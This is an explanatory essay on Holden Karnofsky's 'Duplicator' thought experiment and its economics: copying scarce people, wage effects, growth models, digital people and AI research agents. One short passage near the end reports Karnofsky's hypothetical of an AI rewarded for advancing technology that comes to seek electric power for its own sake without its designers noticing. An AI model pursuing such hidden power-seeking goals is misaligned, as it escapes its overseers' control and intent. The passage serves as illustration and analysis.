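# Karnofsky's Duplicator: instant copying of people and explosive economic growth

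## The copying machine and the value of copying scarce people

The Duplicator is a thought experiment about what would happen to the world economy if people had a machine that made instant, fully working copies of adults. In *The Duplicator*, Holden Karnofsky (2021) argued that the economy, which has doubled every few decades over the last century or so, could come to double every year or even every month.

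Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to Harvard's profile *Holden Karnofsky*, he now works at the AI company Anthropic on its preparations for highly advanced AI. He published the Duplicator post on his blog Cold Takes in July 2021, the second in a series on why the 21st century could be the most important in human history. In the first post, he argues that humanity will probably be able to spread through the galaxy eventually. According to the roadmap that opens Cold Takes' *The Most Important Century*, the Duplicator post explains how "eventually" could become "soon". Later posts apply the same mechanism to digital people (detailed computer simulations of human minds) and to advanced AI.

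The machine comes from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, in which Calvin walks into a box and two identical Calvins walk out. In Karnofsky's version, anyone can quickly copy themselves. The copy starts in the person's present condition and mental state, or in an earlier one (his example is a replica of "Holden as of January 1, 2015"). Copies function normally, unlike the evil or decaying ones in many films. There is no limit on their number, but each has a noticeable cost. Karnofsky does not specify who owns the machine, who pays for a copy or what rights a copy has, and much of the disagreement about living standards depends on those questions.

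Duplication differs from biological cloning. A biological clone shares a person's DNA but begins life as a baby, takes years to grow up and inherits none of the original's memories or training. Pet owners can already buy this kind of cloning, at the price given in the title of IFLScience's *So You've Decided To Clone Your Pet For $50,000* (2026). A duplicated physicist, by contrast, would already know physics and could go back to work the same afternoon.

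### Output, productivity and two kinds of growth

In standard economic models, an economy's output, meaning everything it produces in a year, depends on labour, capital and productivity. Labour is the work people do, and capital, in Karnofsky's loose usage, is nearly everything else that goes into production, such as machines and energy sources. Productivity is how much the economy produces from given amounts of both. A bakery can make more bread by hiring another baker (labour), buying another oven (capital) or finding a recipe that wastes less dough (productivity). People affect output both by doing the work and by having the ideas that make work more productive.

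Growth is exponential when its yearly percentage rate stays constant. An economy that grows a little under 3% a year doubles about every 24 years. Growth is accelerating when the rate rises. If an economy's first doubling takes 24 years and each later one takes half as long as the last, the next three take 12, 6 and 3 years. After 45 years this economy is 16 times its original size, while the steady one is still less than four times its original size.

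Karnofsky claims that today's economy is short of certain people and that copying them would end the shortage. This would raise output once, and growth could then continue at its old pace. He also claims that copying would speed up growth through a loop in which more output pays for more copies, who have more ideas, which raise output again. The economy would need this loop to double every year or month. The claim about scarce people is simpler, and readers of the post attacked it most.

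### What copies of scarce people could do

Karnofsky thinks much of the economy is organised around getting the most from a few people whose mix of skill, experience, relationships and reputation is hard to replace. They are overbooked, and many others spend their working lives saving them time. He gives four extreme examples and says the same is true, to a lesser degree, of almost anyone crucial to an organisation.

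Copies of Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, could work at every level of the company, making decisions as he would and communicating easily with him, or could start new companies. Copies of the US President could meet any voter who asked, interview possible appointees, and study policy questions in depth and report back to the original. Copies of the singer Beyoncé could specialise in different genres, or live different lives and draw on them for different albums. Karnofsky expects people would probably judge at least one copy's music better than the original's, and that this copy could then copy herself. Copies of Jennifer Doudna, the biologist who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, could pursue the experiments she has no time for. Other copies could take up physics, chemistry or computer science and collaborate with her.

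Karnofsky does not quantify this gain, but the economist Robin Hanson offers a rough estimate. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes an economy run by "ems", computer emulations of human brains that can copy themselves. In the Overcoming Bias post *Boost For Being Best*, Hanson supposes that ability at a task follows a bell curve and that employers can pick the best of ten billion people. The best of that many people is, on average, about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean. Hanson uses the spread of today's wages to convert ability into productivity, and finds that the best person at a task is four to five times as productive as the median person and a little over 3% more productive than the second best.

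If a copy of the world's best person did every job, output per worker might rise four- or fivefold. Ordinary growth of 3% a year takes about fifty years to do the same. The gain is enormous but finite, because once the best person holds every post, there is nobody better to copy. The estimate is probably low for the hardest work. One of Hanson's commenters pointed out that the ratio of the best worker's output to the median worker's rises steeply with the difficulty of the task, and has no upper bound for tasks that half the population cannot do at all. Doudna's research is one of those tasks, but the value of her copies also lies mostly in new ideas, so her case is partly covered by the claim about the loop.

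### Is the talent scarce, or the position?

One reader of Karnofsky's post objected that several of his examples are in demand because there is only one of them. People want Pichai's time because he runs Google, and a copy of him in middle management would not reduce the demand for the chief executive's time. Meeting a president or going to a Beyoncé concert would mean less if there were a thousand copies of each person. The reader thought outstanding specialists unknown to the public would be better candidates, such as Steve Davis, an engineer at the rocket company SpaceX.

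The objection affects the four examples to different degrees. It hardly affects Doudna, since an experiment is worth as much whichever copy runs it. It is strongest for the President, because only one person can hold the office, though copies could still read briefings and prepare decisions. Beyoncé falls between them. Recordings already reach every listener at almost no cost, so her copies would add new songs, which are limited by her time, but they would also make her concerts less valuable to fans who pay to see the only Beyoncé. Copying little-known specialists avoids the problem. Going by Hanson's figures, an economy would probably lose little by choosing them, since no single famous person is indispensable where the second best is only about 3% behind.

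Another reader defended the Pichai example, arguing that a copy has the same knowledge and judgement as the original, so a visitor would get the same advice from either. The company could also give every copy the same authority to sign. Websites already work this way, with many identical servers that each have permission to change a customer's record. The original objector answered that people, unlike these servers, go on learning. A hundred chief executives would start with identical memories, but these would diverge every day, and one would soon overrule another's decision without knowing about it.

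The defender replied that any machine able to copy a mind must be able to read and write its contents, and could therefore synchronise copies or freeze them. A frozen copy would stop learning. It would keep notes during a task and clear them afterwards, so it would decide tomorrow as it decided today. This would restore consistency, but it gives the machine powers that Karnofsky never stipulated. His rules do allow a copy to start from an earlier state, so a company could keep making fresh copies of the same well-briefed executive. But it would pay full price each time, and the earlier copies would still be living people with lives of their own. Freezing and resetting suit software much better than biological people. Under Karnofsky's rules, copying relieves a shortage of skilled work far more readily than a shortage of final decisions.

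Copies of ambitious people may also be unwilling to take lesser jobs. A copied chief executive remembers running the company and may refuse to manage a department of it, and a copied president would wake up to find someone else in office. The reader who raised this problem saw no remedy except altering the copies' brains to make them content, which would be morally doubtful. A milder remedy is to copy the person as he was before his promotion, when a middling post was still a step up, though the company would lose whatever he had learned since. Karnofsky also mentions copies made for temporary purposes, and someone might accept a dull assignment for a month that he would never take as a career. Neither remedy works for everyone, so the people worth copying would be those who are very good at a job and willing to do it beside many copies of themselves.

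### Pay and living standards

Another objection is that even willing copies might be paid less than the original. An exceptional employee can bargain for high pay because the employer has no substitute, but a dozen copies would be perfect substitutes for one another. Each would have less bargaining power than the original had, unless they agreed not to undercut one another, as members of a trade union would. The reader who raised this objection wondered whether companies would try to have such agreements outlawed.

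Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a specialist earns $500,000 a year, and that making and supporting a copy costs $80,000 for each year of work. Anyone who makes another copy and offers that copy's services slightly below the going rate still profits, so people keep making copies until pay approaches $80,000. By then total output has soared because there are so many more specialists, but income per head might not have risen. Karnofsky's illustrations don't settle whether it would. In his drawings of the feedback loop, two people live on two units of food, then eight people on eight, then 205 on 205, so population always catches up and each person ends with one unit. In a worked example in a footnote, however, output per person rises from 1 to 1.05 within a year, because productivity grows while the cost of a copy stays the same.

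Hanson and a commenter debated this question in detail, as it applies to ems, in the comments on the same Overcoming Bias post. The commenter argued that an em needs computer time to exist and would bid everything it earns to get it, so any em paid more than the cost of its hardware would lose its job to a copy willing to work for a cent less. Hanson replied that all the copies of one person form a "clan", which pays for their training and marketing in exchange for a share of their wages. He said that contracts with the clan forbid copies from accepting work at bare subsistence, and that clans without such contracts go bankrupt because they never recover their costs. The commenter was not persuaded, objecting that contracts don't enforce themselves and that a copy facing deletion has little to lose by breaking one.

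Hanson's mechanism explains why pay must cover the cost of training, which is a good reason to doubt that wages would fall all the way to the cost of hardware. It gives less reason to expect the copies to live comfortably. Whatever the clan earns above its costs belongs to the clan, and Hanson conceded that it is not obvious how clans would spend it. The surplus is also small. If rival clans compete as hard as they can, the best one can charge only for its lead over the second best, and a lead of 3% gives each worker about 20 extra minutes of leisure in a ten-hour day. Hanson considers this an underestimate and allows up to an hour. Bayesian Investor's 2016 review, *The Age of Em*, was more optimistic and judged most ems too comfortable to count as objects of charity.

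But wages are only one source of income. In a critique of Hanson's book, Econlib (2016) observed that its biological humans can no longer earn wages but still live very well, much as shareholders live off companies in which other people do the work. With a Duplicator, owners of land, machines or shares would likewise gain as output grew, while people with only ordinary labour to sell would compete with copies of the most talented people alive. Those copies could come from very few originals. Hanson guessed on The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, that most ems would be copies of the few hundred most productive humans.

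Karnofsky writes that the Duplicator might end scarcity and material need, or lead to "a dystopian race" in which people copy themselves as fast as they can in the hope of taking over the population, with many possibilities in between. The objection about pay shows that living standards could also stagnate through ordinary hiring, without anyone wanting to take over anything, as long as another copy remained profitable. The outcome depends on whether the number of copies rises as fast as output. Abundance for each person requires some restraint on copying, such as law, custom or a high price per copy, and any such restraint also slows the growth that Karnofsky expects copying to bring.

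### A machine that nobody expects to build

Some readers considered the exercise pointless because the machine is close to impossible. One assumed that it would have to scan a living body without harming it and then assemble another atom by atom, and regarded both steps as magic by present standards. This reader argued that a civilisation capable of them would already be unrecognisable, and would have had easier ways to get more talent long before, since building a single human cell with a chosen genome is simpler than building a whole adult. Another reader objected that a machine that might be 400 years away, or 99,900, is no evidence that this century is special.

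In October 2021, Evan R. Murphy asked on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, whether the Duplicator was a real prospective technology or a simple stand-in for digital people and advanced AI. Karnofsky replied the following January, "The latter." This answers the complaint about atoms, because a computer can copy a program without building a body. The complaint about timing still applies in another form, since the argument bears on this century only if digital people or sufficiently capable AI arrive within it.

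Another commenter on the forum, AppliedDivinityStudies, asked whether people should try very hard to clone the mathematician John von Neumann, and branperr asked whether effective altruists should have more children or help pay for other people's. Karnofsky told both that he had argued only that an extreme kind of duplication would have extreme consequences, and that this implied nothing in particular about biological cloning or birth rates. A cloned von Neumann, like any other child, would need about twenty years of upbringing before contributing anything.

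## How copying people could make growth accelerate

In Karnofsky's drawings of the loop between ideas, output and people, the first two people each have an idea that doubles the harvest, so together they raise it fourfold. The larger harvest feeds eight people, who each have an idea that multiplies it by only 1.5, but together their ideas multiply it about 26-fold. Karnofsky made the later ideas weaker because good ideas may get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Progress still speeds up as long as the number of people grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas.

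Growth models usually include the effect of people on ideas and of ideas on output, but often leave out the effect of output on population. Karnofsky thinks this last effect operated for most of history, when people who produced more could support more children. It stopped with the demographic transition, when richer societies began having fewer children. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, dates the break to about 1880. Since then, extra output has mostly made people richer. Raising a child also takes years of a parent's time, however rich the parent is. With a Duplicator, anyone with enough money could add an adult to the workforce at once.

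| Period | What more output leads to | Pattern of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Before the demographic transition | More people, who have more ideas | Accelerating |
| Since the demographic transition | Richer people | Roughly constant |
| With the Duplicator | More copies, who have more ideas | Accelerating |

### Copying with and without new ideas

Copying would raise the growth rate even without new ideas. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023, revised September 2025), a review of economic models, distinguishes machines that replicate themselves from machines that improve themselves. If each machine builds a fixed number of new machines a year, output grows exponentially. If better designs let each machine build more every year, growth accelerates. For example, the number of machines might double in one year and triple in the next.

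The same arithmetic applies to people. If productivity never changes and each worker's yearly output pays for a tenth of a copy, population and output both grow by 10% a year. Output then doubles about every seven years, compared with about every 24 years today, and population doubles just as fast as output.

The speed of growth depends on the price of a copy. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimated how cheap an AI worker would have to be for output to grow by more than 30% a year without technological progress. That is about ten times the recent growth rate, and both they and Davidson use it to define "explosive growth". Using US figures, they found that a worker would have to cost less than about $15,000 if the economy invested 20% of its output, or about $40,000 if it invested 40%. Their formula applies equally to a duplicated human who does an average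 worker's job.

Any number of people can use the same idea at once, so new ideas add to output in a way that extra workers do not. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) describes an economy that doubles its output by doubling its workers, skills and machines. If it also doubles its technology, its output quadruples. It can then invest four times as much as before, which is enough to triple all these inputs in the next round and raise output ninefold. Without better technology, investment would only have kept pace with the size of the economy.

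### When the loop accelerates

Two forces work against the loop. More people crowd whatever cannot be multiplied, such as land, and ideas get harder to find. A small model shows when the loop overcomes both. In the model, output is

Y = A × L^(1−β)

where A is productivity, L is the number of people and β is the share of income that goes to the fixed input. If β is 0.05, doubling the population without any new ideas raises output by 93%. Machines and buildings do not count as fixed, because a larger population can build more of them. Productivity rises according to

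dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^φ

The left side is the speed at which productivity rises, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the "stepping-on-toes effect". The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects further discovery. When φ is below 1, a constant number of researchers cannot keep productivity growing at a constant percentage rate.

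If the population stays constant, growth therefore slows towards zero, although productivity never stops rising. If the population grows at a steady rate n, productivity growth settles at λn/(1−φ), the rate at which the increase in research effort offsets the increase in difficulty. The ratio λ/(1−φ) is called the returns to research, or r. A 1% rise in research effort eventually raises productivity by r%.

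With a Duplicator, the population depends on output. Suppose people keep making copies until output per head falls to the cost of one person's upkeep. Output per head is A × L^(−β), so the population at that point is proportional to A^(1/β). Putting this into the equation for ideas makes the growth rate of productivity proportional to A^(λ/β − (1−φ)). The growth rate rises with productivity if this exponent is positive, which happens when r is greater than β.

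Adding 1% more people lowers output per person by about β% through crowding, and eventually raises it by about r% through new ideas. If the gain from ideas is larger, each person ends up producing more than their upkeep requires, the surplus supports more copies, and growth accelerates. If the two effects are equal, growth is exponential, and if the loss from crowding is larger, growth slows.

When r exceeds β, output in the model also becomes infinite at a finite date, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. Physical limits would prevent this, so the prediction means that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it. Trammell and Korinek derive an equivalent condition for machines, and note that the economist Michael Kremer used this kind of model in 1993 to explain a million years of human population growth.

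### Testing the condition

The best-known estimate of r comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compares research effort with its results in the United States. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which uses their data, research effort grew by an average of 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015. Productivity growth did not speed up. Bloom and colleagues estimate that each 1% rise in productivity makes the next 1% take about 3.1% more research effort. In the model, this means that 1−φ is 3.1, and r is about 0.32 if λ is 1. Their earlier working paper had 3.4, which lowers r to 0.29. If researchers partly duplicate one another's work, with λ at 0.75, r is 0.31.

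Land and natural resources earn a much smaller share of income. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources below 5%, so r is more than six times β and the condition holds. With β at 0.05, a 1% rise in productivity supports about 22% more people. The next 1% rise takes only 3.1% more research effort, so productivity growth speeds up by about 18%. If β were 0.4, the same rise would support only 2.5% more people, too few to offset the added difficulty, and growth would slow.

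Growth would stop accelerating if the fixed share reached about a third. The share could rise as the economy grew and land or energy became scarcer. It could also reach a third if the number of machines grew more slowly than the number of copies. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) uses a calibration in which capital earns about 30% of income. If the copies had to share today's machines and buildings, the fixed share would be about 35%, just above the estimate of r. For growth to keep accelerating, the economy would therefore have to multiply its laboratories, tools and housing along with its people.

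The Duplicator could also raise r. The average ability of researchers fell as more people went into research, which makes the returns to adding equally able researchers look lower than they are. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that r would be about 0.6 without this effect. Copies of Jennifer Doudna would avoid the effect because they would all be equally able.

A more serious doubt is whether additional researchers produced the productivity growth at all. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) argues that the figure of 0.32 assumes they did, and that the data alone do not support this assumption. The data are consistent with researchers mattering a great deal while ideas quickly get harder to find, but also with λ being close to zero, so that extra researchers hardly matter, perhaps because experiments have to be done in sequence. In that case, a thousand copies of Doudna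 would discover little more than one would. Extrapolation is a further problem, because *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) infers returns to research from a period of steady growth and says the estimate probably won't hold once growth departs from that path.

Even if the extra researchers had no useful ideas, copying could make growth very fast. With β at 0.05, each 1% of productivity growth would support about 20% more people. If productivity kept rising by 1.25% a year, roughly its recent pace, population and output would grow by about 25% a year and double roughly every three years. But the growth rate would stay constant, and Karnofsky's doubling every year or month requires the copies to have useful ideas.

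### Karnofsky's example in numbers

In a footnote, Karnofsky imagines an economy in which 100 people produce 100 units of resources a year. Making one copy of a person takes 10 units, and the 100 people have five ideas, which raise productivity by 5%. In the second year there are 110 people, who each produce 1.05 units, for a total of 115.5. He then raises productivity by another 5%, although there are now more people to have ideas. When he continued the calculation in a spreadsheet, the numbers eventually became too large for the software, whereas a version with steady population growth ran for about a thousand simulated years.

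If productivity growth stays at 5% however many people there are, output growth still accelerates, because each worker can pay for more copies every year. Output grows by 15.5% in the first year. Its growth rate passes 30% after about 18 years, and output more than doubles every year after about 46 years, though it never becomes infinite.

The result is very different if the number of ideas rises with the population, so that 110 people have 5.5 ideas and 200 people have ten. Measure the population L in hundreds, and let growth happen continuously instead of once a year. The example then becomes

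dL/dt = 0.1 × A × L and dA/dt = 0.05 × L × A

Both A and L start at 1. Dividing one equation by the other shows that L always equals 2A − 1, and solving for productivity gives A = 1/(2 − e^(t/20)). Output is about 13 times its original level after 10 years and about 270 times after 13. Output becomes infinite when the denominator reaches zero, after 20 × ln 2 years, or about 13.9 years.

This date is not a forecast. The example has no fixed input, so the copies never run short of land, and no diminishing returns, so the thousandth idea raises productivity as much as the first. It also spends all output on copies and leaves nothing for consumption, unless the price of 10 units covers both a cheaper copy and the consumption that goes with it. Adding the diminishing returns that Bloom and colleagues estimated, where each 1% of progress makes further progress 3.1% harder, delays the explosion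 from about 14 years to about 35 but does not prevent it.

### Has the loop worked before?

Karnofsky also appeals to history. Roodman fitted a growth model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, which rose from $1.6 billion to $73.6 trillion in 1990 dollars. A curve whose growth rate rises with the size of the economy fits these figures well, while exponential growth fits them badly. Projected forward, the model has output becoming infinite around 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. Roodman takes this as a sign that the model stops being accurate at some point before then. Growth was also faster in the 19th century than the model predicts, and has been slower since 1990.

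Davidson's account of the demographic transition helps explain the recent shortfall. Roodman's projection assumes that more output leads to more people, which has not been true since about 1880, so its date of 2047 is a poor forecast for an economy without a Duplicator. But cheap copying of people, or AI systems that could replace human workers, might make the assumption true again, and the fitted curve would then be a rough guide to how quickly growth could rise.

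Ben Garfinkel disputes the evidence for the curve in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an older book, and concluded that a one-off jump around the Industrial Revolution explains the record at least as well as a long acceleration. He also found that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth when one of its key parameters is estimated from newer data, and that it probably exaggerates how much innovation contributed to growth before modern times. One commenter replied that discarding the unreliable figures removes only one piece of evidence for steady acceleration, and that the better data since 1500 still show it clearly.

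Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) offers an alternative to a single accelerating curve. It divides history into hunting, farming and industry, each with its own steady growth rate. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and the model gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years once its transition is complete. The model's average error was 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, though it also has more adjustable numbers, which should improve its fit. If another transition resembled the earlier ones, output would double about every two weeks. Hanson's pattern therefore also allows for a growth explosion, without requiring the ideas loop to cause it, but it rests on very few past transitions.

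In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky replied that the theoretical case would still hold if history turned out not to show acceleration, though his overall argument would be somewhat weaker. He is right that the condition r > β does not depend on ancient population figures. But the estimate of r comes from the United States after 1930, when extra output no longer led to extra people. Only the earlier record could show the whole loop working, and the data for that period are the least reliable.

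## From copied people to copied AI workers

The loop between ideas and output needs only an easy way to add people who have ideas, and software is far easier to copy than a human body. Later in July 2021, Karnofsky replaced the Duplicator with a technology he considers almost certainly feasible. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021), he describes a computer simulation of a particular person that lives in a virtual environment and reacts to events just as the original would. Anyone with enough computers could copy such a person like any other program, so the same growth argument applies.

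Digital people would also have abilities that Duplicator copies lack. They could run faster than biological people, perhaps thousands or millions of times faster. At a thousand times normal speed, a digital person would live through a year in under nine hours. They could also run slowly to save computing costs. A copy could finish a dull task and then retire to a pleasant virtual life at a speed that costs very little, which would make temporary copies more acceptable to the people copied. Someone learning a skill could make hundreds of copies to try different methods, then make many more of whichever copy did best. If a Duplicator made the copies, the unsuccessful ones would still need food and housing.

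Software also lets the operator of a virtual environment reset everyone in it to an earlier moment. A Duplicator can make a new copy from an earlier state, but it leaves existing people as they are. Karnofsky treats resets mainly as a danger, because an authoritarian government could reset its citizens whenever someone was about to remove the ruler. He sees more promise in experiments, such as paying New Yorkers to make copies who move to Chicago and then comparing the two lives. He thinks such comparisons might help the social sciences advance as impressively as physics or biology.

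Many of these ideas come from Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, an earlier and much fuller treatment of an economy of copied minds. Karnofsky cites it on the speed of digital people, retirement for temporary copies, and speeding up or slowing down whole teams so that every part of a project finishes on time. But he finds the book too specific in many places and doubts that a real world of digital people would have much in common with Hanson's. His own argument depends on fewer details. He expects similar consequences from any technology that can duplicate minds and give people extreme control over their environment.

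### AI that does research

Nobody can yet simulate a human brain in the necessary detail, but Karnofsky's next step doesn't require copying a person. *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* uses the name PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) for AI that could do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA might be one system or a collection in which some AIs write papers or design factories, others check the results, and "manager" AIs hand out the work. It could be narrower than a human mind, as long as it could do everything that research requires.

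PASTA systems could copy themselves, make temporary copies and run at different speeds, as digital people could. They might also edit their own minds more freely, since they might have no attachment to an existing personality. Karnofsky doesn't rely on this self-improvement, because he thinks AI that only matched humans at making more PASTA systems could set off the same explosion. The AI of 2021 could not, because people had to do part of the work of finding ideas and making copies cheaper, as they still do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI, but has no system that can design and develop its successor without people.

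It is less clear whether AI must also take over the production of goods. PASTA's definition covers only research, but running more copies of an AI takes more chips and electricity, which somebody has to produce. In a footnote on Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that digital people could manage the whole supply of computers, doing the design work themselves and directing robots in the mines, chip factories and solar-panel plants. This version automates research and the production of the goods that copying requires, but not jobs such as nursing.

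Research alone might still be enough, because PASTA could invent the missing robots or lead quickly to digital people. Until then, the need for human builders and factory workers would limit how fast the number of copies could grow, however quickly new ideas arrived.

### How an AI worker differs from a duplicated person

| | Duplicator copy | Digital person | AI worker in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
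| Cost of a copy | A price per copy, then a person's upkeep | Computing power while running | Computing power while running |
| Speed | Human | Adjustable, perhaps by a factor of millions | Often faster than human |
| Body | Human | None, but could direct robots | None, but could direct robots |
| Range of skills | All of the original's | The original's, except physical work | Uneven |
| Learning on the job | Like the original | Like the original, with resets | Mostly notes kept during a task |
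| Interests of its own | The original's | The original's | Uncertain |

A Duplicator copies people whose education is already paid for. An AI company must first pay for training, which is very expensive, but it can spread that cost over every copy it runs. An idle AI worker also costs almost nothing, whereas a copied person still needs food when not working.

A copy of Jennifer Doudna could plan an experiment, carry it out at the bench and persuade a colleague to repeat it. AI workers have patchier skills, and are strongest in fields such as mathematics and software, where they can work entirely on a computer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, counted mathematics papers posted online before peer review for its *Data Insights* series. The share that acknowledged help from AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution.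 AI help has become common in mathematics within months, but mathematicians still do much of the work, and PASTA would have to do nearly all of it in every science.

Copied AI workers also learn very differently from copied people. AI companies usually train a neural network and then run many copies of the same fixed version, each of which can keep notes while it works. These copies stay consistent with one another, like the frozen executives that one of Karnofsky's readers proposed, but they may all share a mistake. A year in one job also doesn't give them the experience it would give a person. Karnofsky thought a network might need enormous amounts of trial and error to acquire general abilities, but could then learn a science from textbooks as a student does. Notes and reading may therefore replace some of the experience a human researcher builds up.

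A duplicated person has the original's wishes, and can refuse a job or ask for a raise. AI workers aren't paid, so the income from their work goes to whoever owns or rents them. Their goals are also harder to know than a person's. Karnofsky describes a system rewarded for advancing technology. Its successes often give it control over more electric power, so it may come to pursue electric power for its own sake. Its designers may not notice until it is very capable. Copying such a system would also copy the unwanted goal.

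### Computing power as the cost of a copy

A simple division gives the number of AI workers that can run at once:

number of copies = available computing capacity ÷ capacity that one copy needs

The world's capacity to run AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li's November 2026 report for Epoch AI, bases this estimate on all the AI chips sold to date and how well they run agents. Raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold, and most of the difference came from newer chips that suit agents better. If each agent's needs stayed the same, the number of agents would double about every five and a half months. The human population, growing at a little under 1% a year, would take about 80 years to double. Three years at the recent pace would multiply the number of agents almost a hundredfold, though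 Epoch expects growth to slow.

However, the computing capacity each copy needs varies widely. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates that the world's chips at the end of 2025 could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens (fragments of words) a second with a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on how much text the model had to take into account. An agent that has to keep track of a long project therefore uses far more capacity than one that answers short questions. More capable models also tend to need more capacity. If next year's agent needs twice as much as this year's, a 4.6-fold rise in capacity supports only 2.3 times as many agents.

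Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used the division to forecast how many AI agents could run. They estimated how many chips manufacturers could make from 2025 to 2027 from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component in shortest supply, and multiplied this by the number of agents each chip can run. With the most capable models, the chips could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents. If these agents ran nonstop, 168 hours a week, they would supply as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would supply as many hours as 8 billion full-time workers.

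These figures measure hours of work, regardless of quality, and delays in building data centres could mean they are reached later. Demand may also fall short. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of this computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Even if the leading AI developers' revenues kept growing fivefold each year, they would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. In Karnofsky's loop, the output of existing copies pays for new ones. Much of the money for new chips now comes from companies betting on future revenue, so the rapid growth in capacity doesn't yet show that the loop is working.

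### A few fast minds or many slow ones

One reader of the Duplicator post doubted that a vast population of digital minds would ever exist. If a problem would take one person a thousand days, a digital person running a thousand times faster would solve it in a day. A thousand copies at normal speed would each have to understand the problem before dividing it up, and they would have to keep one another informed. Many computers could share the simulation of a single brain and speed it up, because a brain has a huge number of neurons that each fire at most a few hundred times a second. The reader expected each data centre to hold one mind or a handful. Those minds would then enlarge their own memories, which would take fewer resources than running the basic machinery of billions of separate people.

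Another reader replied that chips waste more energy the faster they run, so using faster chips to speed up a mind a thousandfold would cost much more than a thousand times as much. Spreading one brain over more chips also eventually stops helping, because each part must wait for signals from the others. The advocate of fast minds answered that signals in the brain travel slowly and mostly need to reach only neighbouring regions, so there would be less waiting. But the advocate was no longer sure that a few fast minds would win after learning how many artificial neurons existing hardware could already run in parallel.

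Copying also reduces the cost of understanding a problem. One mind could study it on an expensive fast chip and then copy itself, with everything it had learned, onto many cheap slow ones. Today's AI hardware also favours many copies, because a chip can produce more in total by serving many sessions of the same model together, although each session runs more slowly. Tasks that cannot be divided would still go to the fastest minds available.

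The choice matters less for economic growth than it seems, because a thousand minds at normal speed and one mind at a thousand times that speed do the same amount of thinking. The single mind also never duplicates a colleague's work. If the reader was right, the population would be much smaller than Karnofsky imagined, but it could produce ideas just as fast.

### Copies and experiments on the same chips

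Copies of Doudna would compete with her experiments for money, but their thinking would not use up laboratory supplies. An AI that does AI research runs on the same kind of chips that it needs for its experiments, most of which consist of training and testing other models. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips and uses half to run 500 copies of such an AI and half to run 500 experiments. If each copy then needs only a tenth of a chip, the company can run 5,000 copies, but they must share the same 500 experiments. If it instead keeps 500 copies and gives the spare chips to experiments, it can run 950 experiments, which is less than twice as many as before.

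Experiments have been the larger expense, taking most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). The balance may be changing, since Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI currently makes engineering work 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only about 1.15 times as fast. This is roughly what we would expect if engineering took a third of the time needed for progress and everything else, including the wait for experiments, continued at its old speed.

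Better researchers could get more from each experiment. Extra copies could look for errors before a run begins, test ideas on smaller models and stop unpromising runs early. How much this would help is uncertain, because some results may appear only in large models. Other sciences also face less of a conflict, because a mathematician needs few experiments and a biologist's experiments mostly need laboratories, which have their own limits.

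The number of chips can grow too. If AI workers raise output and part of the gain goes toward more chips, a company can run more copies and more experiments at the same time, and the loop can continue at the pace of chip production. Competition for chips is a bigger problem for the prediction that AI research will accelerate sharply before factories can supply more chips.

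## What could hold growth back when workers can be copied

An economy needs many things besides chips, and plenty of one does not make up for a shortage of another. Economists call essential tasks "weak links" because the scarcest one limits total output. How much it does so depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can replace some of another. If the elasticity is 1 or above, an unlimited amount of a single task would be enough for unlimited output, but if it is below 1, every task is essential.

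Suppose that an economy needs thinking and physical work in equal measure, and that the elasticity is 0.5. Output is then

Y = 1 / (0.5/Y₁ + 0.5/Y₂)

where Y₁ is the amount of thinking and Y₂ is the amount of physical work.

| Thinking | Physical work | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

A hundred times as much thinking does not quite double output, and increasing it without limit adds only another 1%. The last row shows what a Duplicator could achieve. It copies whole people, who can do physical work as well as think, so both tasks grow together and neither becomes a bottleneck. AI that can only think leaves physical work as scarce as before. Karnofsky's comparison of AI to the Duplicator therefore works best for AI that, with the help of robots, can do nearly everything people do.

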